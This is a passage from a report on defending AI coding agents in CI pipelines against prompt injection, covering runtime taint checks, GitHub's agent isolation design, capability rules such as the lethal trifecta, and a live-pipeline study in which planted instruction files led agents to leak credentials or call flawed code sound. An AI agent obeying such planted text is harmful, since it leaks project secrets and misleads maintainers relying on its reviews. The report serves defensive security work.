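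### Checking each action before it takes effect

Li and colleagues' PACE system lets the planner read untrusted text, but before a tool runs, it freezes the call's arguments and makes two checks. The path check looks for a recorded route from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect. The effect check compares what the call would do with what the user's authenticated request authorised. Content in web pages and tool results cannot expand what the user authorised.

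Li and colleagues tested the parts separately with Qwen on 1,167 cases. Checking whether anyone had authorised an action (the effect check) was much more useful than checking whether untrusted text might have influenced it (the path check). On AgentDojo, each check alone stopped every attack in the sample, but utility fell from 76.8 percent to 13.6 percent with the path check and 64.6 percent with the effect check. On AgentDyn, the path check stopped every attack but the agent completed no tasks, while the effect check allowed 1.7 percent of attacks and kept utility at 36.7 percent.

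Across eight full benchmarks and three models, the complete system had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It lost at most three points of utility. Li and colleagues described two configurations but tested only the more permissive one. If the effect check accepts a call that the path check would block, this configuration can restore the call. The formal guarantee of separation from untrusted data doesn't cover restored calls.

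The effect check depends on a trustworthy request, but a pipeline may have no user to write one. The maintainers' workflow file could serve as that request. If the pipeline instead based the agent's permissions on the issue that started the run, a stranger could set them by opening an issue.

Shell commands are harder to check in advance, because a short command can start a script whose effects nobody can predict. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, address this by watching what a command does. Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox, records every file it opens and sends its network traffic through a proxy. It then combines the labels:

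ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(sites contacted)

The symbol ⊔ means the most restrictive of the labels, which for integrity is the minimum, as in the low-water-mark rule. Flowsh holds the command's file changes in a separate layer until it has checked them against this label. For example, a command that has read untrusted data may still change files in the task's own directory, but not the Git hooks there, which run code later. Flowsh checks network requests before they leave because it can't recall them afterwards. It also stores each file's label with the file, so a later session that opens the file inherits its restrictions.

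Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on the 89 shell tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on 17 office tasks of their own, some of which involved triaging or fixing GitHub issues. They also built 19 attacks from the office tasks. In the runs reported below, nobody was available to approve blocked actions, as is normal in a pipeline. "Simple tracking" means labeling the agent's context without monitoring inside the shell.

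| Defence | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 94.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Simple tracking | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0% |

Flowsh completed the most work of the defences that stopped every attack. The standard sandbox completed more but let three of 39 attacks succeed. Most of Flowsh's failures on the office tasks came from combining untrusted text with confidential data, and it finished only six of those 27 runs. It finished all six runs that combined untrusted text with public data. That result is encouraging for public repositories, but six runs are very few, and the result does not apply to a pipeline that holds secrets.

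Flowsh made agents 17 to 34 percent slower and increased their token use by 17 to 55 percent. It also stops every process when a command ends, so tasks that need a server running in the background fail.

### Reconstructing a run and proving a limit

Cai and colleagues' system, NeuroTaint, analyses an agent's logs after the run. It builds a graph of what the agent read, stored and retrieved, including across sessions. For each sensitive action, it looks for text that matches an untrusted source in wording or meaning. If it finds none, it asks a model whether the agent would still have acted the same way if the source had contained something neutral. This can reveal influence that text matching misses, but it relies on one model's judgement of how another would have acted.

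Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, in half of which untrusted content influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES found 108 and raised 106. They wrote the benchmark around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint is designed to detect, whereas FIDES is designed to block actions, which it can do without explaining them.

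Such an audit could help maintainers work out which issue led an agent to make a bad change, but it comes too late to protect a key the agent has already leaked. It also relies on logs that nobody has tampered with. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works and found little reporting of tamper-protected logs.

Garby and colleagues use the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, to work out what anyone can prove about an agent whose model behaves unpredictably. Every value in the language carries a label, including the conversation with the model. A program can copy or clear a conversation, so a developer can build the two-model pattern, or a different one, without changing the language.

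Their main theorem is a form of noninterference. Take two runs of a program that differ only in their untrusted inputs u and u′. Leaving aside runs that never finish, and as long as the program doesn't deliberately raise a label, the theorem says roughly that

Pr(trusted result = v | u) = Pr(trusted result = v | u′) for every value v.

A proof shows that someone who supplies untrusted content can't change even the probability of a trusted result. The proof holds no matter how well the model resists attacks, and it covers programs that run code the model writes. The proof assistant Lean has checked both the proof and the interpreter that calls the model.

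An agent written in this language withstood all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Its utility with the checks on roughly matched CaMeL's with the checks off. The theorem relies on correct labels, so it offers no protection if a project marks a stranger's comment as trusted.

Most of this evidence comes from office work or general tool use, not software development.

| System | Tested on | Kind of work |
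|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo; AgentDyn in Li and colleagues' rerun | Office assistance and general tool use |
| FIDES | AgentDojo; WASP in Li and colleagues' rerun | Office assistance and web tasks |
| PACE | Eight agent-security benchmarks, including AgentDojo, AgentDyn and WASP | General tool use and web tasks |
| Flowsh | Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 17 new tasks | Shell work, and office work that includes GitHub issues |
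| NeuroTaint | TaintBench, InjecAgent and ToolEmu | Logs from general-purpose agents |
| LLMbda calculus | AgentDojo's banking tasks | A simulated bank |

Only Flowsh has results on a shell benchmark, and Terminal-Bench contains no attacks. Its attack results come from the office tasks.

### Can attackers adapt?

An attacker can't change an issue's label by repeatedly rewording it. Kim and colleagues tested the worst case by letting the simulated attacker choose the model's output as soon as any malicious text reached the model. Flowsh still blocked all 40 attack runs.

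Li and colleagues searched for attacks that would get past PACE, making up to 50 attempts on each of 30 targets. They succeeded on 21 targets when the agent was undefended and on none when PACE protected it. With so few targets, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4 percent. PACE's check for copied secrets also detects only a fixed set of encodings, so it misses paraphrases and translations.

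Attackers can also exploit actions the agent is still allowed to take. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could make the isolated model return an empty summary without breaking any rule. Some of the attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census tried to dictate an agent's verdict. The low-water-mark rule would not prevent that if the project lets an agent give verdicts after reading strangers' text. The project has to set each tool's requirement according to the damage that misusing the tool could do.

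### Where does the tracking stop?

A guarantee covers only the flows that a system tracks. Garby and colleagues found two places where CaMeL's tracking fails. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when it runs the line that changes the variable, but skipping that line can also reveal a secret. It also doesn't track the code that retries a failed plan, so repeated failures can leak a secret bit by bit. The researchers designed the LLMbda calculus to close such gaps.

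Flowsh gives one label to everything from the same website. If an agent fetches GitHub comments through the shell, Flowsh can't distinguish a maintainer's comments from a stranger's. Kim and colleagues also labelled package registries as trusted in their evaluation. The malicious TanStack releases came from the npm registry, so installing one under that setting would not have lowered the agent's level.

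The default for unlabelled data also matters. Flowsh falls back to the strictest treatment if its monitor misses a file access. Microsoft's feature treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it, and the company has asked users whether to reverse this default. For a pipeline that reads strangers' text, the stricter default seems clearly better, because a missing label would then cause a failed run that somebody notices.

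Labels also have to persist between jobs. A label stored on a GitHub runner's disk is lost when the machine is deleted, so the cache would have to save the label along with the file.

### Who may raise a label?

Under the low-water-mark rule, a run can only lose authority, so some useful work requires an exception. Flowsh completed 88.2 percent of the office tasks when a program that never made a mistake could approve blocked actions, compared with 58.8 percent when no approver was available. But Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that people approve about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Flowsh requested approval 1.2 times per completed office task, compared with 6.7 times for a lax sandbox that requests approval whenever it can't guarantee safety. No one has tested whether people make better decisions when they see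 fewer requests.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that verified origin could justify some exceptions without a person present. For example, signed documentation or a code change from an authenticated maintainer might receive a less restrictive label. A policy would have to authorise each exception, and the system would still check the agent's actions at runtime.

Exceptions should also be easy to find afterwards. Garby and colleagues point out that when FIDES accepts a short answer drawn from untrusted text, a reviewer can't tell from the run whether it was an intended exception or a real leak. In the LLMbda calculus, a program can raise an integrity level only through an explicit "endorse" instruction, which doesn't weaken the guarantee about secrets. A pipeline could keep these instructions in the workflow file on the default branch, where maintainers can review them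 and outsiders can't add their own.

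## What must an agent in a pipeline be isolated from?

Read gates and taint rules work only if every input has the correct label. Isolation is designed on the assumption that a wrong label will sometimes let hostile text take control of the agent, and it limits what the agent can reach when that happens.

There is good evidence for this assumption. In October 2025, 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, letting the attacker adjust the text after each failure. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that the attacks beat most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Models have improved since, but attackers still succeed occasionally.

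In its March 2026 account of the Agentic Workflows architecture, GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and misuse legitimate ones. The design therefore divides a run among several components.

| Component | What it holds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent container | The agent's program and the repository's files, but no keys | Running commands and editing files |
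| Firewall | A list of permitted domains | Carrying the agent's web traffic |
| API proxy | The key for the model provider | Forwarding requests to the model |
| MCP gateway | The repository token and the keys for other tools | Running the tools that read from GitHub |
| Safe outputs | A list of proposed changes | Passing those changes to a separate job |

A container is an isolated environment that shares the machine's operating system. The isolation should hold even if the agent runs malicious code inside the container. According to GitHub, breaking that isolation would require a flaw in the firewall, the gateway, the container software or the underlying machine.

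### Keeping secrets out of the agent's environment

Isolating an agent from keys prevents it from leaking them. In GitHub's design, the agent sends its model requests to a proxy, which holds the key in a separate container.

Isolating a coding agent in a container is inconvenient because the agent needs compilers and other programs that are already on the machine. Installing them again inside the container would mean duplicating the set-up and opening the firewall to more sites. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on covering the right folders. Microsoft's test of the Claude Code action obtained the key because one of the agent's tools could still open a file that exposed it.

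The proxy also does not check which program is calling it, so malicious code in the container could presumably run up the project's model bill without seeing the key.

A short-lived credential reduces the damage if this separation fails. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced in June that these workflows could use the built-in repository token instead of a long-lived personal access token, which maintainers previously had to create and store.

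### Restricting the network and the repositories it can read

GitHub puts the agent on a private network whose only exit is a firewall, which blocks any domain that the maintainers have not listed. This makes it harder for the agent to send data to an attacker's server or download an untrusted program. Maintainers can add a group of sites at once, such as those Python or Node projects need.

Leaving a site off the allowed list can break a legitimate task, which creates pressure to lengthen the list. Even with a short list, the agent can install a malicious package if npm is on it. The package's code would run in the container, where it should find no keys, so restricting network access and keeping secrets out of the container support each other.

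Limiting which repositories an agent can read protects private data that it has no reason to see. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that the agent's GitHub tools can, by default, read the current repository and all public ones. Reading another private repository requires extra authorisation. Maintainers can also use the "current" setting to restrict the tools to the current repository. The agent then can't trace a bug into a related project, which is a real drawback for companies that split one product across many repositories.

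The organisation in the GitLost demonstration had granted that extra access. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes the technology executive Vijendra Malhotra, who argues that private repositories had worked as a boundary only because all their readers were human employees.

GitHub has since added a protection against such leaks. Under its October 2026 specification for safe outputs, the gateway stops private workflows from sending data to public places unless the maintainers opt out, and the compiler's strict mode rejects the opt-out. The specification refers to private workflows, so it may not cover a workflow like GitLost's, which ran in a public repository but could read private ones.

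### Following a comment to publication

A staged write is a change that the agent proposes and a separate job carries out. Suppose a triage agent wants to comment on the issue that started its run. The specification and GitHub's architecture guide give roughly this sequence:

1. The agent calls a tool for adding comments. The tool checks the format of the request and adds it to a file. Nothing appears on GitHub yet.
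2. The agent finishes. A script searches the run's files for the exact values of known secrets and masks them. The job then uploads the file for later jobs to use.
3. A detection job downloads the file. A second AI agent, which cannot write to the repository, looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
4. A write job starts with permission to edit issues. It validates the request and counts the proposed comments. If the agent has proposed more than the maintainers allow, the job rejects them all.
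5. The job cleans the text and removes links to unapproved sites, if the maintainers have listed approved ones.
6. The job confirms where the comment should go. By default this is the issue that started the run, whatever number the agent supplies.
7. The job posts the comment. Unless the maintainers turn it off, a footer links to the run that produced it.

The sixth step prevents the mistake in Google's Gemini triage example, which used the issue number the model returned without checking it. The footer is a limited provenance record. It identifies the workflow, the run and usually the triggering issue, but not the other texts the agent read.

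Staging adds at least one job, as GitHub acknowledges, and the detection step adds a model call. The agent also can't see the result of a write during its run. To mention an issue it has just proposed, it has to use a temporary identifier, which the write job later replaces with the real number.

The detection agent is the weakest of these checks because it is a language model reading text that an attacker may have influenced. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks. The fixed limits on type, number and destination are more dependable because no wording can change them.

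Code is harder to stage than comments. In GitHub's specification, the component that pushes code has to find the right repository in a folder where the agent can also write. An agent could plant a misleading copy there, so GitHub uses a list made before the run and checks the destination again before pushing. The agent still wrote the code being pushed, so the receiving project has to review it.

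The protections in GitHub Agentic Workflows cover only writes that go through safe outputs. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that they do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. A maintainer who adds either has to secure it separately.

### Separate caches and fresh machines

A release workflow should never load files that a less trusted run could have written. Separate caches guarantee this, but they slow releases because the release job must download and build its dependencies again.

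GitHub's separate stores for agents' notes follow the same principle. A less trusted run can read notes from a more trusted one, but not the reverse. A triage agent that reads everyone's reports therefore can't pass what it has learned to an agent that fixes code, even though some of it would be useful. If the maintainers change the policy on whose content the agent may read, the next run starts with an empty store.

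In the job order that GitHub publishes, the agent's job saves its cache before the detection job starts. A failed verdict would therefore cancel the proposed writes but might leave the cached files in place.

Starting every run on a fresh machine removes programs and altered files that an attacker left on the old one. GitHub's own runners work this way, but a company's own machines may not. Setting up each machine takes time, and the agent loses context from earlier runs. A passage that Willison (2025) posted describes the dilemma that clearing an agent's memory removes the poison along with the context, while keeping it preserves both.

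Files that the workflow restores to a new machine can still compromise it. TanStack's malware arrived this way, through the cache. GitHub also has an optional feature that stores an agent's notes in an issue comment and copies them to the next machine, so those notes need the same protection as a cache.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Few projects will adopt every separation, so security researchers have looked for simple rules about which capabilities one run may combine. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) describes the best known, the "lethal trifecta": an agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, takes in text from untrusted sources and can send information out. GitLost involved all three, through a private repository, a stranger's issue and a public comment. Removing any one of them would have prevented the leak.

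Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely because he doesn't trust products that claim to catch most attacks. He considers a filter that catches 95 percent of attacks a failure, since an attacker will look for the other 5 percent.

His rule covers only theft. An agent that reads a stranger's issue and adds malicious code to a public project needs no private data at all. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this by broadening two of the properties. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the following:

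- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

One of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent, is close to a pipeline. The agent can access production systems (B) and change them (C), so its developers must keep untrusted inputs (A) away from it. They filter everything it reads by author, and a person can restore material that the filter wrongly removed. This filter is a read gate based on input provenance. The rule gives a reason for such a gate, since a project that can't give up B or C has to give up A. A public triage agent would more naturally give up B by working without access to secrets or anything else sensitive.

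Willison liked the rule but soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for example in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

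Under Ayzenberg's reply, the rule still holds but is harder to apply. Cline's triage agent had access to a sensitive system because it could write to a release workflow's cache, but it looked like a case of A and C because its own credentials gave it little access to anything sensitive. Maintainers can classify an agent correctly only if they know every path from its outputs to something important.

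Another weakness is that the rule covers only one session. A triage agent could follow it and still leave a comment or cached file that a second agent with more authority reads as trusted. The two agents together would then break the rule, even though each run complied with it. Meta allows an agent to change its combination partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then cutting off communication before it opens internal systems. That order prevents theft, but in a pipeline the web text could still affect whatever the agent leaves behind.

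Human approval is also a poor fallback for overnight automation. Meta admits that a user may approve a warning without thinking, and that some background processes won't fit the rule because asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

Finally, the properties are coarse, since adding a label and publishing a release both count as changing state. Microsoft uses a lower threshold and treats a workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted GitHub content and has any one of secrets, file-reading tools or external channels. This is probably the better warning for pipelines, but it applies to so many agents that maintainers can't use it to decide which to fix first. Both rules are most useful when a maintainer is designing a workflow and can still leave a capability out.

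### Which separation would have stopped each attack?

For each recorded case, the table lists the separation that would most directly have stopped the attack. Some of the cases are researchers' demonstrations. Nobody has confirmed how the thief obtained Cline's token.

| Case | How the damage could spread | Separation that breaks the chain |
|---|---|---|
| tj-actions, March 2025 | Imported code wrote a job's secrets to its log | Secrets kept out of jobs that run third-party code |
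| Gemini CLI, December 2025 | The agent copied its keys into an issue | Keys kept outside the agent's environment |
| Claude Code action's app check, January 2026 | An outsider's text reached a run that could change code | A read-only token and staged writes |
| Cline, February 2026 | A triage run could write to a release workflow's cache | Separate caches |
| Comment and Control, April 2026 | Three agents could run commands where secrets were stored | Keys kept outside the agent's environment |
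| Claude Code action's file tool, spring 2026 | One tool ran outside the sandbox and could reach a key | Every tool inside the sandbox, and the key outside it |
| TanStack, May 2026 | A pull request's files reached the release run | Separate caches |
| Documentation page, reported June 2026 | An agent added malicious code to a page | A staged write that a person reviews |
| GitLost, July 2026 | The agent read a private file and posted it publicly | Read access limited to one repository |
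| Commands in issues, September 2026 | Strangers' text ran in a shell | Secrets kept out of the job, which limits the damage but doesn't stop the command |

Keeping secrets away from untrusted text and code would have helped in half of these cases. A restricted network would block attempts to send secrets to an outside server, like several of those in Nakibly and Babo's census, but it is not the main remedy for any of these cases because so many of the leaks went through GitHub itself, in issues, comments and logs. A fresh machine is not the main remedy for any of them either. In the Cline and TanStack cases, the shared cache would have carried the files to the new machine.

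### Isolation levels inferred from the cases

These cases suggest graded levels of isolation, each including the ones before it. The levels below are an inference from the cases, not an existing standard, and are separate from SLSA's requirements for isolating builds.

| Isolation level | What it adds | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the agent shares a machine with secrets or a write token | Anything the job can do |
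| 1 | No secret or write token within reach of the agent's tools; a separate job makes a fixed set of changes | Poison a cache, leak private files, propose bad changes |
| 2 | A fresh machine, and no cache or notes that a more trusted run will load | Leak private files, propose bad changes |
| 3 | Access only to data that the readers of its output may also see; a list of permitted sites | Post misleading text, apply wrong labels, propose bad changes |
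| 4 | A person's approval for every change to code and every endorsement | Mislead that person, or give a wrong answer that needs no approval |

Level 1 comes first because a stolen credential can still work after the run ends, giving an attacker access to everything it unlocks. Level 2 protects the project's releases and therefore its users. A company with confidential code and no public releases might reasonably put level 3 before level 2.

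The same product can fall at different levels. With its default settings in a public repository, GitHub Agentic Workflows appears to reach level 3, because the agent reads public material and can contact only listed sites. The workflow in the GitLost demonstration could also read private repositories and reply in public, so it reached level 2 at best. Level 4 is the hardest to sustain in a busy project because maintainers must spend time on every run, and their approval means little if they stop reading what they approve.

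### What isolation does not prevent

A wrong review verdict can pass every check in GitHub's write path. If hidden text persuades an agent to describe a dangerous pull request as harmless, the agent still produces one correctly formatted comment on the right pull request, with no secrets or forbidden links. Attackers have already tried to dictate verdicts, and this requires only the access the agent needs for its job.

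GitHub accepts the remaining risk that an agent may stay within its limits and still write something plausible but inappropriate. It recommends monitoring and periodic review. Meta likewise says its rule is not meant to prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

The harm depends on what happens after the verdict. If a workflow merges whatever the agent approves, the outsider in effect has permission to merge, although the agent never held a write token. If a maintainer decides, a reassuring comment may still lead to a more hurried review. An agent can also write code with a subtle flaw, or mark a real security report as a duplicate so that nobody reads it. The mislabeled report is especially hard to notice because the only trace is an ordinary label on a closed issue.

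## How well do input restrictions work in live pipelines, and what do they cost?

Isolation cannot stop a stranger's text from producing a wrong verdict, but a pipeline can keep that text away from the agent. This restriction also denies the agent's help to outsiders with honest contributions. Isbarov and colleagues measured both effects with GitInject, a testing framework they published in June 2026 and later revised.

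### Real workflows in temporary repositories

For each run, GitInject creates a new public repository, installs a real workflow with its secrets, and submits an attack in a pull request, issue or comment. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any project. Afterwards GitInject queries GitHub for the result, such as whether a token has appeared in a comment, and deletes the repository. This check doesn't use a language model, so the text that misled the agent can't affect it.

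Some attacks leave no such trace, because they succeed when a reviewing agent fails to mention a flaw. A second model judged those reviews, and the researchers read every reported verdict.

The study covered five workflows built on four agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Cline. Some of the eleven attack scenarios didn't suit every workflow, so the researchers tested 23 combinations. They ran each one five times with each model they tested on it. The attack worked against at least one model in 15 of the combinations.

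| Attacker's aim | Combinations tried | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make a reviewer overlook a flaw | 6 | 5 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the project's model bill | 4 | 4 |

Every agent failed to resist at least one attack that the researchers rated as high severity. None of the workflows needed a maintainer's approval to start. Requiring approval blocks all of these attacks until a maintainer approves the run, but an approved run is as vulnerable as one that needed no approval.

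### Why simulations misjudged the same attacks

Most tests of agent security run in a simulation, where a program intercepts the agent's tool calls and returns made-up results. Isbarov and colleagues ran their pipeline attacks through three such benchmarks and compared the outcomes with those in live pipelines on GitHub. Of the 69 cases they used, each combining an attack, a model and a task, 14 succeeded in the live pipelines.

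| Simulator | Real successes it detected (of 14) | False alarms (of 55) | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

The two simulators with the higher agreement detected nothing. They scored well only because most of the attacks failed anyway.

The missed attacks depended on things that exist only on a real runner. For example, the step that checks out a project's code can leave the repository token in a file on the machine. That file doesn't exist in a simulation, so an agent that obeys the attacker finds nothing and the simulator records a failed attack. The false alarms occurred because the simulator lacked a real runner's protections. A real runner may hide secrets from the agent's commands or block its network traffic, and without those barriers the simulator counts the attack as a success.

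GitHub's own rules can matter as much as the runner in determining whether an attack works. One attack hid instructions in a test's error message, which a repair agent would later read in the logs. It worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. The workflow never started from an outsider's fork, because it needed a piece of event data that GitHub leaves out for forks. The researchers dropped the attack from the study.

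None of these three benchmarks was designed for pipelines, and a simulator that modelled the runner would be a better test. Until one exists, AgentDojo scores, including those for runtime labels, are weak evidence of how a defence would perform on GitHub.

### The same instruction by two routes

GitInject's central experiment delivered the same malicious instruction either in a pull request's description or in an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, that the pull request added. The model and the workflow stayed the same.

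Each model faced two attacks of this kind, one to steal a credential and one to influence a review. In the second, the pull request added security code with a weakness, along with an instruction file that put such code outside the reviewer's scope. Claude reported the weakness when the file was absent, but described the code as sound and raised only minor points when it was present.

| Model | Attacks that worked from the description (of 2) | Attacks that worked from a file (of 2) |
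|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 2 |

The file attacks succeeded against seven of the nine models, which gives fourteen paired comparisons. In ten of them, the file worked where the description had failed, and in the other four, both worked.

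The problem comes mostly from the software around the model, which loads an instruction file from the proposed version of the repository and treats it as the project's own guidance. GitHub records that the file came from an outsider's unmerged pull request, but the software doesn't use that record. A model trained to follow its operator then has good reason to comply with the file.

Choosing a different trigger event helps only partly. The ordinary pull request trigger prevents theft of Google's model key, because GitHub withholds that secret from forks. But an agent that can still run under that trigger may treat a stranger's file as guidance and give a bad review.

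The difference between the two routes mostly held up when Isbarov and colleagues varied the conditions. They had a model reword each attack ten times and tried the new versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 file versions worked and all 20 description versions failed. They also rebuilt the Claude attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, where the file versions succeeded in every run. The description versions always failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, however, the description alone stole a token in five runs out of five and swayed a review in one. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a contributor's text from the operator's, but they didn't confirm this.

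Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both file attacks, although the software loaded the file for them too. A more capable model won't necessarily resist, since both attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study. The experiment can't separate the effects of capability, training and system prompt, so a maintainer has no basis for assuming that the next model will resist.

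### What the countermeasures stopped and what they cost

The researchers then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation, to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Defence | Attacks that worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | What still got through |
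|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | Everything |
| Keep the repository token out of the checked-out files | 6 | 5 | Wrong verdicts, theft of Google's model key, inflated bills |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 | Wrong verdicts, inflated bills |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 3 | 4 | Attacks in the description, inflated bills |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 9 | 4 | Everything except an automatic merge |
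| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 | None of the nine |
| Token, tool and Markdown defences together | 2 | 4 | A wrong verdict, inflated bills |
| Those three plus the author filter | 0 | 3 | None of the nine |

Keeping the token out of the checked-out files is the easiest restriction to recommend. It takes one line in the workflow file, prevented three attacks and did not reduce the number of completed tasks. It doesn't protect other credentials, such as the key for the model.

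Restricting the agent's tools stopped all the credential thefts, but one ordinary task needed the shell. The restriction didn't prevent wrong verdicts, because an agent can overlook a flaw without using any tools. Removing the agent's permission to merge doesn't correct a wrong verdict either, and a maintainer may still rely on it.

Removing Markdown files stopped all six file attacks, but the agent could no longer complete one task, probably the one that compares documentation with code. This defence may become less effective because vendors keep adding ways to configure an agent. The Gemini CLI can load custom commands from TOML files, and the Claude Code action supports custom tools written in Python or TypeScript. Nobody tested these as routes for an attack, but a Markdown filter wouldn't cover them.

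The author filter was the only defence that stopped all nine attacks by itself. It works on the trigger event, so the agent never starts on an outsider's pull request. Adding the other three defences prevented one more ordinary task from being completed and brought no further benefit in this test.

### How far the zero can be trusted

The zero result is largely due to the choice of attacks. All nine came in pull requests from people outside the trusted list, so a filter that blocks those people was bound to stop them, whatever the text contained. It would not have stopped an attack from a hijacked maintainer's account or a malicious instruction file that a maintainer had already merged. The other three defences could still help in those cases, so there is reason to keep them despite the lower score. The test also left out the two attacks that arrive through issues, because none of these configurations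 covers that path.

The number of ordinary tasks the filter blocks also depends on who submits them. If outsiders had submitted all five in the test, the filter would have refused all five. Most presumably came from trusted authors, so "4 of 5" describes a project where trusted people make most of the requests. A project that installed an agent to help with outside contributions would lose most of the benefit, much as GitHub's triage agents did when the read gate hid community issues from them.

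Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the other three defences for projects that want automated review of outsiders' pull requests. Two attacks still get through that combination, and one of them produces a wrong verdict, so these projects have to treat the agent's approval as advice.

Five runs also establish very little. On GitHub, all five runs of a given attack and model had the same outcome, which looks decisive. But if an attack fails n times out of n, the 95 percent upper limit on its true success rate (by the Wilson method, which the researchers used) is

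3.84 / (n + 3.84).

For five failures, this gives an upper limit of 43.4 percent, so an attack that never worked in the study might still work almost half the time. By the same method, an attack that worked five times out of five could have a true rate as low as 56.6 percent. Lowering the upper limit to 1 percent would take about 380 failures in a row. The same uncertainty applies to the good results for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The table also can't rank defences that are close together, because a single ordinary task separates a score of four from a score of five.

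### Are newer models resistant enough to do without restrictions?

Vendors have released stronger models since the ones in GitInject, so a maintainer might ask whether input restrictions are still worthwhile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections in internal tests, up from 96.23 percent for an earlier model. In an indirect injection, the instruction comes in material the agent reads, as it does in a pipeline. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41 percent of the time, compared with 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

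OpenAI's internal figure may make Astra look somewhat better than it is, because OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to both train and test the model. The company also reports an outside test with 1,810 attacks that the security firm Gray Swan selected from its public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed against Astra in an estimated 8.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

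The first of those competitions best shows what determined people can do. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded if it caused a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also kept the agent's final answer from revealing it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the coding scenarios, it was 2.51 percent.

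These models date from 2025, so the rates are out of date. Two other findings are probably more durable. Successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Attacks that beat the most resistant model also succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time against each of the other models. Gray Swan has continued the competition with newer models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds up to August 2026.

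### What success rate would be tolerable?

The answer depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | Where it comes from | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's internal tests | 2% | 19% | 88% |
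| 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, public competition | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2.51% | 13 models, coding scenarios in the competition | 22% | 92% | Almost 100% |

A hundred attempts is realistic for a workflow that anyone can trigger, since the September 2026 campaign against shell scripts produced dozens of posts within an hour. Flooding a single project would probably attract attention, but maintainers do miss attacks. Most of the attempts Nakibly and Babo found were still online in November.

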